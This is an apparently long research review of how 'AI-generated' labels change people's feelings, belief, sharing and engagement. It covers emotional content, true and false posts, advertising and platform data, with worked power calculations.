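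AI labels could also produce the same results by making people react slightly more negatively to everything. Pleasant content would then seem less pleasant, while hostile content would seem as hostile as before or more so. In that experiment, ratings of all three expressions were slightly lower when the faces were marked as fake, although only the fall for smiles was reliable by itself. Rubin and colleagues also found that attributing sympathy to AI lowered positive emotions and raised negative ones. The experiment with Norwegian songs is some evidence against this explanation, because sadness and tension did not rise when listeners thought the music came from AI.

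Alternatively, labels may weaken feelings that depend on someone's intentions, whether pleasant or not. Sympathy comforts people and insults hurt them partly because another person means them. If so, a label should make an abusive message from a bot hurt somewhat less, but have little effect on the pleasure of seeing an AI-generated sunset or the disgust at an AI-generated wound. This would fit the strong evidence on supportive messages and the weaker, less consistent evidence on music.

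Existing studies cannot show which of these explanations is right because they used different material for different emotions. Most of the evidence on pleasant feelings comes from supportive messages and songs, while the evidence on hostile feelings comes from angry faces and political videos. The political evidence is also mixed, since a correction failed to repair opinions of Pelosi and Buma but worked well against the scandals in Dan's experiment. Labels probably reduce the comfort people get from sympathetic messages, but there is no good evidence yet that hostile feelings are generally harder to reduce.

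A direct test would use matched pairs of items, such as a kind and a cruel message of the same length, or a picture of a rescue and one of an attack. Researchers would randomly show each item with a plain "AI-generated" label or with none, and ask people how they themselves felt. To detect an effect of 0.2 SD with 80% probability, they would need about 400 people in each group, far more than the 30 in either of the experiments on faces. They could use fewer people if each person saw both labelled and unlabelled items.

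## Do labels fail on emotionally charged content?

No study has shown that AI labels generally fail on emotional content. One set of experiments found that labels had less effect on conspiratorial and partisan news than on factual news. Others found that labels hurt emotional posts and advertisements more than informative ones. Most of these studies were too small to measure such differences well, and several changed the topic or politics of the content along with its emotional tone.

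### What would count as failure

The claim that labels fail on emotionally charged content describes an interaction, in which a label changes people's responses less when the content is emotional than when it is calm. To test it, researchers have to compare the label's effect on the two kinds of content. For example, they could ask people to rate from 1 to 5 how much they believe a calm or an alarming report of a flood, shown with or without a label.

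| Version of the report | No label | Label | Effect of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 3.0 | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| Alarming, if the label works equally well | 3.5 | 3.3 | −0.2 |
| Alarming, if the label works half as well | 3.5 | 3.4 | −0.1 |

People believe the alarming report with a label (3.3) more than the calm report without one (3.0), even if the label reduces belief in both equally. The alarming wording causes this gap but does not make the label less effective.

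For the same reason, finding that emotional content still influences people after a warning does not show that emotion weakens warnings. Clark and Lewandowsky's faked confession still swayed people who knew it was fake, but the experiments did not compare it with a less emotional version.

Researchers also have to test belief and feelings separately, because emotion could weaken a label's effect on one and not the other.

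### Conspiratorial and partisan news

Zhao, Zhou and Wang (*Journalism*, 2025) ran the most direct test, a set of three experiments with 1,600 people. They attributed factual, conspiratorial or partisan news items to either AI or a human. Readers could not reliably tell which items came from AI unless the items were labelled. They judged items labelled as AI-generated less favourably and responded to them less warmly, whether or not the items were accurate.

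This drop was smaller for conspiratorial and partisan items. People were also more willing to engage with and share these items, even when they thought AI had written them. Zhao and colleagues conclude that "emotional resonance can override source skepticism".

Only the smaller drop in ratings supports the claim that labels fail on emotionally charged content. The greater willingness to share, like the higher belief in the alarming flood report, is an effect of the content and would exist even if the label worked equally well on everything.

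The content in the experiments also differed in more than emotion. A conspiracy theory is less plausible than a factual report, and a partisan story appeals to readers' loyalties. Someone who shares a labelled story because it helps their party may not feel any strong emotion.

Comparing the AI label with a human label, also a weakness of the studies of sympathetic messages, could by itself make the AI label's effect seem to depend on the type of content. If a human byline makes a factual report seem more credible but not a conspiracy theory, the gap in ratings between the two labels will be smaller for the conspiracy theory, even if the AI label lowers ratings of both by the same amount.

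### The same claim in calm and emotional words

Phillips, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested fact-checks, not AI labels, in *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims*. To separate emotion from content, they wrote two versions of each false claim, one in fairly neutral language and one in negative emotional language. In two experiments with about 1,000 people each, some participants saw a fact-check before rating the claims on five-point scales.

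The table shows the changes in belief, in points. The fact-check effects are approximate and come from the interactions and percentages the team reported.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of emotional wording, without a fact-check | −0.33 | −0.36 |
| Effect of a fact-check on the calm version | −1.12 | −0.64 |
| Effect of a fact-check on the emotional version | −0.66 | −0.43 |

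Fact-checks lowered belief in the emotional versions by a third to two-fifths less than in the calm ones, because people already doubted the emotional versions and had less belief to lose. Emotion was not protecting the falsehoods, even though the smaller drop fits the claim that labels fail on emotionally charged content. Among people who saw a fact-check, belief in the emotional version was 0.13 points higher than in the calm one in the first experiment and 0.15 points lower in the second.

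In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, too, readers may have already rated conspiracy theories so low that an AI label could not lower the ratings much further. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that ratings bunched near the bottom of the scale may explain part of their own result.

It is less clear whether people reacted to a feeling or to a style of writing. In the second experiment, some pairs of claims differed clearly in how much they upset people, while others differed mainly in wording. Emotional wording lowered belief about two-thirds less in the first set of pairs, which suggests that people distrust emotional language as a style. The paper's discussion, however, describes the opposite pattern.

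*When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested an actual AI disclosure and found no reliable difference in its effect between extreme and neutral articles. In the experiment, 180 Americans read an article about the US disaster agency FEMA that a language model had rewritten in one of the two tones. They rated it, learned that AI had modified it, and rated it again. Average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 5.43 to 4.98 for the extreme versions and from 5.24 to 5.18 for the neutral ones.

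If anything, disclosure had a larger effect on trust in the emotional article. But participants also saw the original article before the second rating, so they may have lost trust because they could see what the AI had changed. The paper's abstract reports that disclosure slightly improved trust overall, but its results show a small fall.

### Emotional posts that lose more from a label

*AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* (Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer, 2026) provides the clearest contrary result. In two experiments, 325 and 371 people looked at Instagram profiles whose pictures were labeled as human-made, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Some posts were informative, such as a product description, while others were meant to create a feeling or a personal connection, such as a travel influencer's picture of a sunset.

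The table shows how much the AI labels reduced emotional engagement, in percentage points, compared with the human label. Sørensen gives these figures in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, an article from the researchers' university.

| Label | Emotional posts | Informative posts |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enhanced | −24 | −13 |
| AI-generated | −46 | −27 |

The "AI-generated" label therefore caused a loss about 19 points larger for emotional posts than for informative ones. Wessel argues that people expect a real person behind an emotional post because they use social media to connect with others. Showing the label after viewers had seen the post reduced the loss by about 13 points when a person had made the content and AI had improved it, but made no difference for fully AI-generated posts.

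Whether the label really worked better on emotional posts depends on how engaging the posts were to begin with. If emotional posts scored 85 with a human label and informative ones 50, both would have lost 54% of their engagement:

$$\frac{46}{85} \approx \frac{27}{50} \approx 0.54$$

A difference in points can disappear when researchers measure the same losses as percentages. This would weaken the evidence that the label affects emotional posts more than other posts, but it would not mean that the label fails on emotional ones.

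Advertising research supports the same conclusion as the Instagram experiments. In seven preregistered experiments, *The AI-Authorship Effect* found that consumers who believed AI had written an emotional marketing message were less loyal to the company and less likely to recommend it. The effect was weaker when the message was factual or when AI had only edited the text.

Morosoli, van der Goot and colleagues (2025) compared political news with news about culture in a survey experiment with 207 people. An AI label made both kinds of news less credible, but it made people less willing to share news only when the news was political. Political news is probably the more emotional of the two, so this result also conflicts with the idea that labels fail on emotional content. However, the study varied the topic rather than emotion alone, and people may care more about the source of news that could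 affect how they vote.

These results and those of Zhao and colleagues could all be correct if labels mainly weaken feelings that depend on a real person being behind the content, as the studies of sympathetic messages suggest. A label would then weaken the emotional response to an influencer's personal moment, but a partisan story can make readers just as angry at the other side whoever wrote it, as long as they believe the accusation. Nobody has yet tested warm personal posts and hostile political ones in the same experiment.

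### Anger, upsetting images and sharing

Emotional falsehoods could spread widely even if labels worked equally well on them. Misinformation provokes more moral outrage than accurate news, as Kellogg Insight reports, and receives more angry reactions on Facebook. *Do Heuristic Cues Affect Misinformation Sharing?* (Sun and Xie, 2026), a meta-analysis of 31 studies, found that anxiety had the strongest link with sharing misinformation of the five cues examined. The correlation was 0.34, so anxiety accounts for about 12% of the variation in sharing.

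People can share emotional content more while believing it less. Phillips and colleagues analysed more than 33,000 posts on X to which users had attached corrective notes. The expected number of reposts was 2,281 for posts with very little negative language and 3,047 for posts with a great deal. If a label cut all sharing by a tenth, the more negative posts would still get about 2,740 reposts, more than the less negative posts got without a label. However, users were less likely to rate a corrective note as helpful when the note contained emotional language.

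*Domain-specific emotional effects of deepfakes on news-sharing behaviour* isolated emotion better than this, but used no labels. In its two studies, with 487 and 479 people, researchers changed how negative an AI-generated picture was and kept the news story the same. More negative pictures made people more willing to share political news but not entertainment news. Replacing them with milder pictures made people less willing to share political news, even if they had at first wanted to share it. Since the effect of emotion depended on the topic, an experiment that changes both emotion and topic at once cannot show that emotion alone caused its result.

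Anger in particular might weaken labels if it makes people ignore where information comes from. *Feeling angry makes people more likely to share news from low-credibility sources* (Dolan, 2026) describes three experiments in China by Haoyang Jiang, Xiaozhe Peng and colleagues that tested this idea with ratings of source credibility. In one, 116 students read false headlines about moral wrongdoing. Students asked to rate their own anger were more willing to share headlines from low-credibility sources than those asked to rate their disgust or answer a neutral question.

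This is the right kind of interaction, but attention may explain it just as well as anger does. In another of the experiments, with 223 people, participants also relied less on the source when the researchers asked them to think about whether the news was accurate. Any question that directs people to the content may distract them from a notice about its origin.

In the remaining experiment, 63 students recalled a memory that made them very angry and then decided whether to share true and false headlines. Anger made them decide faster and on less evidence, but did not change how well they told true headlines from false ones. A lower threshold for sharing would make angry people share more of everything, labelled or not. Unlike a credibility rating, an AI label does not show that a source is unreliable.

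### Warnings about emotional manipulation

If emotion is the problem, platforms could label posts that are emotionally manipulative. Software can detect manipulative language without checking whether a claim is true, so these labels would be easier to apply than fact-checks. In *Flagging Emotional Manipulation*, Jamieson, Hara and Akiyama (2025) tested several such labels on true and false health posts with 945 Americans and found that people's reactions depended on the type of label.

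Another approach is to teach people about the tactic in advance. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, showed British Instagram users aged 18 to 34 a 19-second advertisement about fearmongering, which used the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer" as an example. One to ten days later, they used an in-app poll to ask users to identify the manipulation in another invented headline. Of 403 people who had seen the video, 59.6% answered correctly, compared with 38.2% of 403 people who had not. Five months later the gap was 22 points, although the team probably polled different people.

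This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. Instagram's advertising tools did not allow fully random assignment, only about 1% of users answered the poll, and the video group included only people who had watched at least half of the video. The poll also had a single headline and two answers. People who had just seen a video about emotional manipulation might have chosen the answer about manipulation because it was familiar. Without a calm headline for comparison, the team could not tell whether these people had become better at recognising manipulation or only more suspicious.

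People who recognise manipulation may also still be swayed by it, and the poll did not measure belief, feelings or sharing. Greater suspicion could do harm if it makes people doubt true news that is upsetting. In a further experiment by Phillips and colleagues, with 509 people, emotional wording lowered belief in true headlines by 0.14 points and in false ones by 0.35. Van der Linden and colleagues reply that, according to recent meta-analyses, such lessons help people recognise manipulation without making them unduly sceptical of credible content.

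### How large a study would have to be

Detecting an interaction requires many more participants than detecting a simple effect. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning that a study would detect a real effect of a given size four times out of five. To reach that power, the effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error, which is the typical amount by which an estimate differs from the true value by chance.

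Suppose that a label lowers belief by 0.2 SD. With *n* people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2/n}$ SD, so each group needs

$$n = 2 \times \left(\frac{2.8}{0.2}\right)^2 = 392$$

people, or about 800 in total. Now suppose that emotion halves the label's effect to 0.1 SD. The researchers need four groups (calm and emotional content, each with and without a label), and they are looking for a difference of 0.1 SD between two effects. The standard error is now $\sqrt{4/n}$, so each group needs

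$$n = 4 \times \left(\frac{2.8}{0.1}\right)^2 = 3{,}136$$

people, or about 12,500 in total. That is 16 times as many as before. Half of the original effect is four times as expensive to detect, and comparing two effects instead of measuring one multiplies the cost by four again.

The next table applies this calculation to sample sizes researchers have used. It assumes four equal groups and one rating per person. These assumptions are generous to studies that split people into more groups, but too strict for studies in which each person rated several items.

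| Participants | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power | Chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD |
|---|---|---|
| 207 (Morosoli and colleagues) | 0.78 SD | 6% |
| 371 (Seeger and colleagues, larger experiment) | 0.58 SD | 8% |
| 1,600 (Zhao and colleagues, all three experiments together) | 0.28 SD | 17% |
| 12,500 | 0.10 SD | 80% |

A small study that finds a significant interaction probably overestimates its size. If the true difference were 0.1 SD, chance would have to inflate the estimate to about 0.2 SD for it to be significant in a study of 1,600 people, and to about 0.4 SD in a study of 371. Chance may therefore explain part of the conflict between the published results. The fact-check experiments needed only about 1,000 people because fact-checks changed belief much more than AI labels usually do, and because each person rated several claims.

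Effects on sharing are even harder to study. In the American experiments on misleading AI images, a plain AI label lowered intended sharing by only about 0.06 standard deviations. Even if emotion removed that effect entirely, a study would need about 35,000 people to detect the difference, and the result would have little practical value.

For belief and feelings, a better design could keep the required sample manageable. Each person would rate 16 posts about different claims, eight in calm versions and eight in emotional ones. Half the participants would see an "AI-generated" label on every post, and the other half no labels. Comparing each person's ratings of emotional posts with their own ratings of calm ones would largely cancel out differences between generally trusting and generally sceptical people. If such differences account for a fifth of the variation in ratings, about 630 people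 would be enough to detect a 0.1 SD interaction. A sample of 2,000 would be safer, since people also differ in how strongly they react to emotional content.

Results depend on the posts tested as much as on the participants. When Phillips and colleagues compared 45 claims, emotional wording lowered belief by 0.22 points on average, but the effect varied between claims with a standard deviation of about 0.27 points. On those figures, emotional wording would raise belief in roughly one claim in five. An experiment with a single article, like the one about FEMA, could easily get an unusual result, so a decisive study would need dozens of claims.

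Researchers should choose claims that people find neither obviously true nor obviously false, so that a label can lower belief in both the emotional and neutral versions. They should also check beforehand that the emotional versions provoke stronger feelings than the neutral ones. Including both hostile political posts and warm personal ones would show whether labels fail on emotional content in general or only on content that makes people angry.

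## Do people notice labels and act on them outside the survey?

Many people do not notice AI labels or soon forget them, even on a page they have just read. In studies on real platforms, labelled posts and advertisements got fewer likes and clicks, but the researchers could not fully control who saw the labels. They also measured engagement, which can fall for reasons other than disbelief.

### How a survey differs from a feed

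Survey participants are paid to look at a post, but on a feed they might scroll past it after a second. Surveys therefore probably exaggerate how many people read a label, and so how much it changes the average response. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot experiment, for example, nearly everyone remembered the label, but it had stayed on the screen throughout the chat.

Most experiments also measured whether people intended to share a post, which could overstate or understate a label's effect on actual sharing. People who want to seem careful may say a label put them off, then share the post anyway. Others may say the label makes no difference, but hesitate before sending colleagues a picture marked as AI.

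An experiment that shows people a label once can't measure how they respond after seeing hundreds. Someone who sees the label on an account's posts every day might stop trusting the account or unfollow it, or they might stop noticing the label, which psychologists call habituation. None of the label experiments described so far followed people through weeks of labelled posts, so it isn't clear which is more likely.

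Surveys can also understate a label's effect because they ask each person about a post in isolation. On a platform, every share brings new viewers who can share it again. Suppose that a label makes each viewer 7% less likely to pass a post on. By the fifth round of sharing, the number of shares would be about 30% lower:

$$1 - 0.93^5 \approx 0.30$$

### A news article with a real or AI-made picture

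*AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) measured a choice that participants thought was real. In a preregistered experiment, 2,870 British adults read an article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site written by academics. Each participant was randomly shown either the original news agency photograph or a close copy made with the image generator DALL·E. A random half of the photographs carried the agency's credit, and a random half of the AI images carried the caption "AI-generated image (created using OpenAI's DALL·E)".

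Participants then chose whether to receive the site's weekly newsletter. The team never sent it, but participants learned this only at the end. After choosing, they answered a yes-or-no question about whether the picture was AI-generated.

| Picture | Asked for the newsletter | Said the picture was AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, no credit | 36.5% | 47.2% |
| Photograph, agency credit | 39.3% | 42.9% |
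| AI image, no label | 37.0% | 45.8% |
| AI image, AI label | 37.2% | 51.6% |

Neither the type of picture nor the caption significantly changed demand for the newsletter. Adena and colleagues call this a precise null result, but the estimate for the label is not very precise. Judging by the published percentages, the label's effect could be anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 5. A fall of 5 points would mean losing more than an eighth of the subscribers.

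The answers about the picture are more striking. Without captions, people called the real photograph AI-generated about as often as they did the AI image, so they were mostly guessing. The label raised the share who gave the right answer for the AI image by only 5.8 points. If *r* is the share of people who remembered and believed the label, and everyone else guessed as they would have without it, then

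$$0.458 + r(1 - 0.458) = 0.516, \quad \text{so} \quad r \approx 0.11$$

On this estimate, the label registered with about 11% of readers, with a plausible range from 1% to 20%. Adena and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain the low figure, since readers spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average. But people can spend that long on the text of an article without reading the caption under its picture.

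People who thought the picture was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to ask for the newsletter, even when they had seen the real photograph. They also considered the site less accurate and trustworthy. If the belief caused the lower demand, this would explain why the label had so little average effect. A label that convinces an extra 5.8% of readers, and makes each of them ten points less likely to subscribe, lowers demand by only about 0.6 points.

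However, the team did not randomly assign people's beliefs, and asked about them only after people had chosen. Someone who already distrusts the news may both refuse a newsletter and assume that its pictures are fake. The team therefore used a statistical method that relies only on differences in belief caused by the randomly assigned captions. The estimated effect on demand was negative but very imprecise. The published percentages suggest a fall of about 26 points, with an interval from a fall of more than 90 points to a rise of more than 40. The same method found a significant drop in the site's perceived quality, but this estimate is also uncertain because the captions changed beliefs so little.

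Adena and colleagues also conclude that AI images raise demand when readers do not recognise them, but their data do not show this. They compared people who mistook the AI image for a photograph with people who mistook the photograph for an AI image, so the difference they found is the same ten-point gap between people who thought the picture was real and people who thought it was AI-generated. Among people who thought the picture was real, demand was about the same whether it was a photograph or AI-generated.

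Platform data also suggest that few people pay attention to labels. Wessel told Sørensen that, by Meta's figures, about 6 in every 100,000 users engaged with its AI labels. That figure probably counts only people who tapped a label for more information, so many more may have seen one.

### Likes and comments on TikTok

Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024), in *Made with AI*, used TikTok's rule requiring creators to disclose AI content as a natural experiment, comparing responses to posts from before and after the rule. According to *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*, a summary by the marketing newsletter Science Says, the analysis covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts. Posts with a disclosure got 7–8% fewer likes and scored about 7% lower on a combined measure of engagement.

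Nobody randomly assigned these disclosures, so the drop may have other causes. Creators may disclose AI use mainly on posts that took less work, which viewers would like less anyway. TikTok's software may also show labelled posts to fewer people, which would reduce likes even if no viewer minded the label. Carney and colleagues also ran eight preregistered experiments, where researchers can control who sees a disclosure, and report that disclosure lowered engagement in these too. The combined results are good evidence that disclosure reduces engagement, but weaker evidence that it does so by 7% on TikTok.

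*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), an audit of TikTok by the research group AI Forensics, found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts. This result conflicts less with the natural experiment than it seems to. Like counts vary enormously between posts, so a small sample can easily miss a 7% gap. The audit also took its posts from the top search results, as Rijsbosch and colleagues explain, so any posts that labels had made less popular might never have been included. Creators had added nearly all of the labels themselves, so labelled posts may have differed from the others in many ways.

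The losses on TikTok are also much smaller than the 46 percentage points that Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer found for emotional posts, but their online experiments measured emotional engagement instead of likes. Sørensen says these experiments show how users respond when they notice a label. If most TikTok users overlook the label, a large effect on the few who notice it could produce a small average loss.

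Using AI and disclosing it can have opposite effects. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) used detection software to identify AI-assisted posts on LinkedIn and found that they tended to get more engagement than other posts. This comparison was not randomised either, and people who write with AI may also be better at promoting themselves. But the result is some evidence that readers do not penalise AI writing itself when it is unlabelled.

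### Clicks on labelled advertisements

The largest reported loss comes from advertising, where telling consumers that an ad was made with generative AI reduced clicks by up to 31.5%. The figure comes from research by Hyesoo Lee, Vilma Todri, Panagiotis Adamopoulos and Anindya Ghose, which combined a laboratory experiment with a field study. Their abstract, which appears in Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025), gives 31.5% as the upper limit, while NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* omits "up to".

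The field study used Google's network of banner advertisements. According to *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, a blog post by Dataïads, which sells AI advertising tools, the campaign ran ten versions of advertisements for cosmetics and beauty brands and received 105,999 views and 4,026 clicks.

| Advertisement | Share of views that led to a click |
|---|---|
| Human-made, no label | 3.73% |
| AI-made, no label | 4.44% |
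| With an AI disclosure | 2.56% |

The 31.5% is the gap between the first and last rows, or about 12 fewer clicks for every 1,000 views. According to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*, it compares labelled AI advertisements with unlabelled human ones. That would answer an advertiser's question about whether to replace a human design with a labelled AI one, but not how much the label itself costs. If the labelled versions of the fully AI-made advertisements also got 2.56%, the label reduced their clicks by 42%:

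$$\frac{4.44 - 2.56}{4.44} \approx 0.42$$

Dataïads, however, describes the labelled advertisements as otherwise identical to those in the comparison, in which case 31.5% is the label's own effect.

A bigger problem is that two versions of an advertisement can reach different audiences. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025) warn that the testing tools of Facebook and Google Ads do not assign advertisements to people at random, so researchers can't use them to establish causes. Braun and Schwartz (2024) explain in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* that a platform's software predicts which users are likely to respond to each advertisement and shows it to them, even during a test. A difference in clicks may therefore reflect the audience as well as the label. This problem probably affects the field study by Lee and colleagues, which ran on Google's network, but their laboratory results make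 a real effect more likely. People in the laboratory rated identical images lower when they knew AI had made them.

*AI in disguise*, a much larger study without labels, also suggests that people avoid advertisements they recognise as AI-made. It analysed more than 16 billion views and 116 million clicks on a display advertising platform, using a quasi-experimental comparison instead of random assignment. Advertisements with AI-generated images got more clicks than those with human-made images, but only if they did not "look like AI". This resembles the gap between believers and doubters in the newsletter experiment, although images that look like AI may also just be worse.

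The advertising industry has already used such numbers to argue for narrower labelling. According to MediaPost's *IAB* (2026), the trade body IAB cites a loss of about a third of clicks. It accepts that loss where AI could mislead consumers, but argues that labelling harmless uses "penalizes advertisers without protecting consumers". The argument depends on people seeing the label. Google is putting its AI disclosure in a panel that users open from a three-dot menu or an information icon. Few people are likely to open it, so advertisers would probably lose far fewer clicks than with a visible label, and far fewer consumers would be informed.

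### Disbelief, dislike or avoidance?

Someone may ignore a labelled post because they doubt what it shows, because they dislike AI, or because working out what is real takes effort. Much of the content on TikTok makes no factual claim to disbelieve. Carney and colleagues argue that the lower engagement comes from a weaker parasocial connection (the one-sided bond that followers feel with a creator), not from concerns about quality or a general aversion to AI.

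Viewers felt less connected partly because they thought the creator had made less effort. In Science Says' summary, disclosure lowered perceived effort by 15.6% and the sense of connection by 14.5%. Disclosure didn't reduce engagement when the AI tool seemed complicated to use, as with Photoshop's Neural Filters. Disbelief doesn't easily explain this, because a picture isn't more truthful if it was harder to make. The finding fits the studies of sympathetic messages, in which people valued the care behind the words.

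Disbelief may matter more in cosmetics advertising. A photograph of someone's hair after using a shampoo is weak evidence that the shampoo works, whereas an AI-generated picture is no evidence. A shopper may ignore a labelled advertisement for this good reason, or because AI advertisements look shoddy to them. Click data can't show which.

In an experiment by Chen, Wang and Hao, described in Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI*, disclosing that a TikTok product video was AI-generated lowered its perceived quality but made people more willing to engage with it, perhaps out of curiosity. The 479 participants, on a Chinese survey platform, saw a screenshot of the video, half with a headline stating that it was AI-generated and half without. The experiment measured intentions after a single screenshot, and the curiosity may fade once AI videos are familiar.

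Viewers can avoid a video without deciding whether they believe or like it. Gong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of AI content labeling*, studied avoidance in two online experiments with 760 people, using simulated versions of TikTok and the Chinese video site Bilibili. Some videos had a clear AI label, some had an ambiguous one such as "suspected AI-generated", and others had none. People were more inclined to avoid videos with the ambiguous label than those with a clear label or no label.

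The team attributes the effect to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two conflicting ideas. People normally assume that a realistic video is real, but they can adjust when a clear label identifies it as AI-generated. An ambiguous label creates a doubt that takes effort to settle, and scrolling on is the easiest way to end the discomfort. Gong and colleagues found that people who felt more of this discomfort avoided the videos more, which fits this explanation, but something else, for example a general dislike of AI, may cause both. The effect also depended on whether the label matched how the video was made and whether the video was about AI.

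This matters for platforms that rely on detection software, because the software often can't establish whether a video is fake, and "suspected" may be the most accurate label. Scrolling past suspected videos reduces the damage from harmful fakes, but it also means people miss genuine videos because of an unresolved doubt.

Platforms could tell some of these reactions apart using data they already collect. If people avoid labeled posts, they should spend less time on them, and if they watch the posts but dislike them, the number of likes per full viewing should fall. Neither number measures belief, so platforms would also have to ask some viewers whether they believed what they saw.

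## What do labels do to true posts, unlabelled posts and people who disclose?

AI labels lower belief in true posts as well as false ones. They may also make people trust unlabelled posts slightly more, and they can make creators who disclose their use of AI somewhat less credible. Most of these side effects are small, but so is the benefit, since labels usually lower belief in false posts with AI images by 0.11 to 0.23 SD.

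### True headlines

The early evidence on true content comes from two preregistered experiments with 4,976 people, reported in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024). In the first, Americans saw 16 headlines, half of them true, laid out as Facebook posts. For each story, some people saw the original headline and others saw one that ChatGPT had written from the same article. Half of the participants rated the headlines' accuracy from 1 to 6, and the rest said how likely they were to share them.

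The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered the perceived accuracy of ChatGPT's headlines by 0.21 points (95% interval 0.08 to 0.33), and true headlines lost about as much as false ones. Intended sharing fell by 0.12 points, which could be due to chance. Human-written headlines wrongly labelled as AI-generated also lost 0.12 to 0.20 points, depending on the comparison. A "False" label lowered ratings of false headlines more, by 0.56 points, so participants did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false".

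Such a label does not help readers tell true headlines from false ones, but it made true headlines only modestly less credible. Without labels, participants rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones, so a labelled true headline was still far more credible than an unlabelled false one. They also rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the originals without labels, and labelling ChatGPT's versions roughly cancelled that advantage.

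*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments with 11,044 people, in which labels on AI images reduced people's belief in political news posts and their willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. *It Works When It Works* (Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong, 2025), however, found that labels on political images made people think humans had played less part in creating the images, but did not change how truthful the images seemed or how much people wanted to engage with them.

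Readers can reasonably believe a claim somewhat less when its picture is labelled as AI-generated, because the picture is no longer evidence for the claim. A headline doesn't provide that kind of evidence in the first place, so readers have good reason to discount a labelled headline only if they expect AI to make more mistakes than the unnamed author of an unlabelled one.

### False posts that gained credibility in China

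*Visible sources and invisible risks* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports that an AI label made false posts more credible, which is worse than lowering belief in everything. Lin and Zhang had GPT-4 write eight posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X. Four gave correct information about food safety or disease prevention, and four repeated rumours that experts had debunked. The survey software randomly added a red notice to some posts, "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI", and 433 people rated how credible each post was from 1 to 5.

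The table shows ratings in points above or below those of labelled true posts, calculated from the published model.

| | No label | Label | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| True posts | 0.209 | 0 | −0.209 |
| False posts | −0.626 | 0.087 | 0.713 |

Without labels, people rated true posts about 0.84 points higher than false ones. With labels, that gap disappeared. False posts scored slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance.

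Lin and Zhang suggest that people see AI as objective and competent but cold. Its apparent objectivity would make false posts that sound factual more credible, while the lack of a human expert would make the explanations in true posts less convincing. Lin and Zhang did not measure whether participants saw AI this way. People with more negative attitudes to AI did show a smaller rise for the false food posts and a larger fall for true posts, but almost any explanation based on opinions of AI would predict that. The theory also doesn't explain why AI's supposed objectivity didn't help true posts, which sounded factual too.

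Alternatively, the notice may have distracted people from the content, so that they gave all labelled posts similar ratings. This would lower the ratings of true posts and raise those of false ones. For this explanation to hold, people must also have assumed that AI text is usually reliable, because labelled posts scored nearly as high as unlabelled true posts. The wording may have encouraged that assumption, since "detected" could suggest that the platform had checked the post.

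The design also made a crossover easier to find. Lin and Zhang used a pilot to select false posts rated between 1.5 and 2.5 and true posts rated above 3.5, so ratings of the false posts had much more room to rise than to fall. The two false food posts also account for most of the effect on the four false posts. For people with average attitudes to AI, the label raised the credibility of the false food posts by 1.05 points, while the implied rise for the false disease posts is only about 0.37. Something peculiar to one or two posts could therefore explain much of the result. Lin and Zhang found no significant variation between posts, but they acknowledge that eight posts are too few for a strong test.

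Li and Yang's larger Chinese experiment on similar topics found no such rise. A rise of 0.71 points is far too large to come from chance differences between participants, so the results probably differ because of the posts, the notice or the design. Until someone repeats the experiment that found the rise with dozens of rumours, it is weak evidence that labels generally help falsehoods.

### Why a missing label can make a post look real

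If a platform labels some AI images, viewers may assume that the unlabelled ones are real. This is called the implied authenticity effect. Pennycook and colleagues found a similar effect with fact-checks, where warnings on some false headlines made headlines without warnings seem more accurate.

The assumption is partly sensible. Let *q* be the share of images that are AI-generated and *c* the share of those that carry a label. If real images never carry one, the chance that an unlabelled image is AI-generated is

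$$P(\text{AI} \mid \text{no label}) = \frac{q(1-c)}{q(1-c) + (1-q)}$$

When half of the images are AI-generated and half of those carry labels, an unlabelled image has a one in three chance of being AI-generated, compared with one in two if there were no labels. Viewers should therefore trust unlabelled images more. When 10% of images are AI-generated and 30% of those carry labels, the chance falls only from 10% to about 7%, so a missing label should make little difference to viewers' trust.

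Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the effect in their preregistered German experiment in April 2025. Each of the 877 participants saw 12 Instagram-style posts, mostly about politics. Six had real news photographs, and six had AI-made or AI-altered images, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. One group saw no labels. The other participants saw a label headed either "AI-generated" or "Misleading" on three of the six AI images.

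Participants answered whether the event in the picture had really taken place, on a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely). The team calls this perceived authenticity, although the question was about the event and not the picture. The "AI-generated" label lowered the answers by 0.091, or 0.27 SD, and the "Misleading" label lowered them by almost the same amount. When other posts carried labels, answers for unlabelled posts were higher by 0.019, or 0.057 SD (interval 0.014 to 0.100).

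The gain was 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images. Only the first was statistically significant, although the difference between the two could be due to chance. If these estimates are right, labels improved people's judgement overall, because most of the extra trust went to photographs of real events. They also suggest how many AI images a platform has to label before the benefit exceeds the harm. Labels would reduce total belief in AI images if they covered more than about 11% of them:

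$$\frac{0.011}{0.091 + 0.011} \approx 0.11$$

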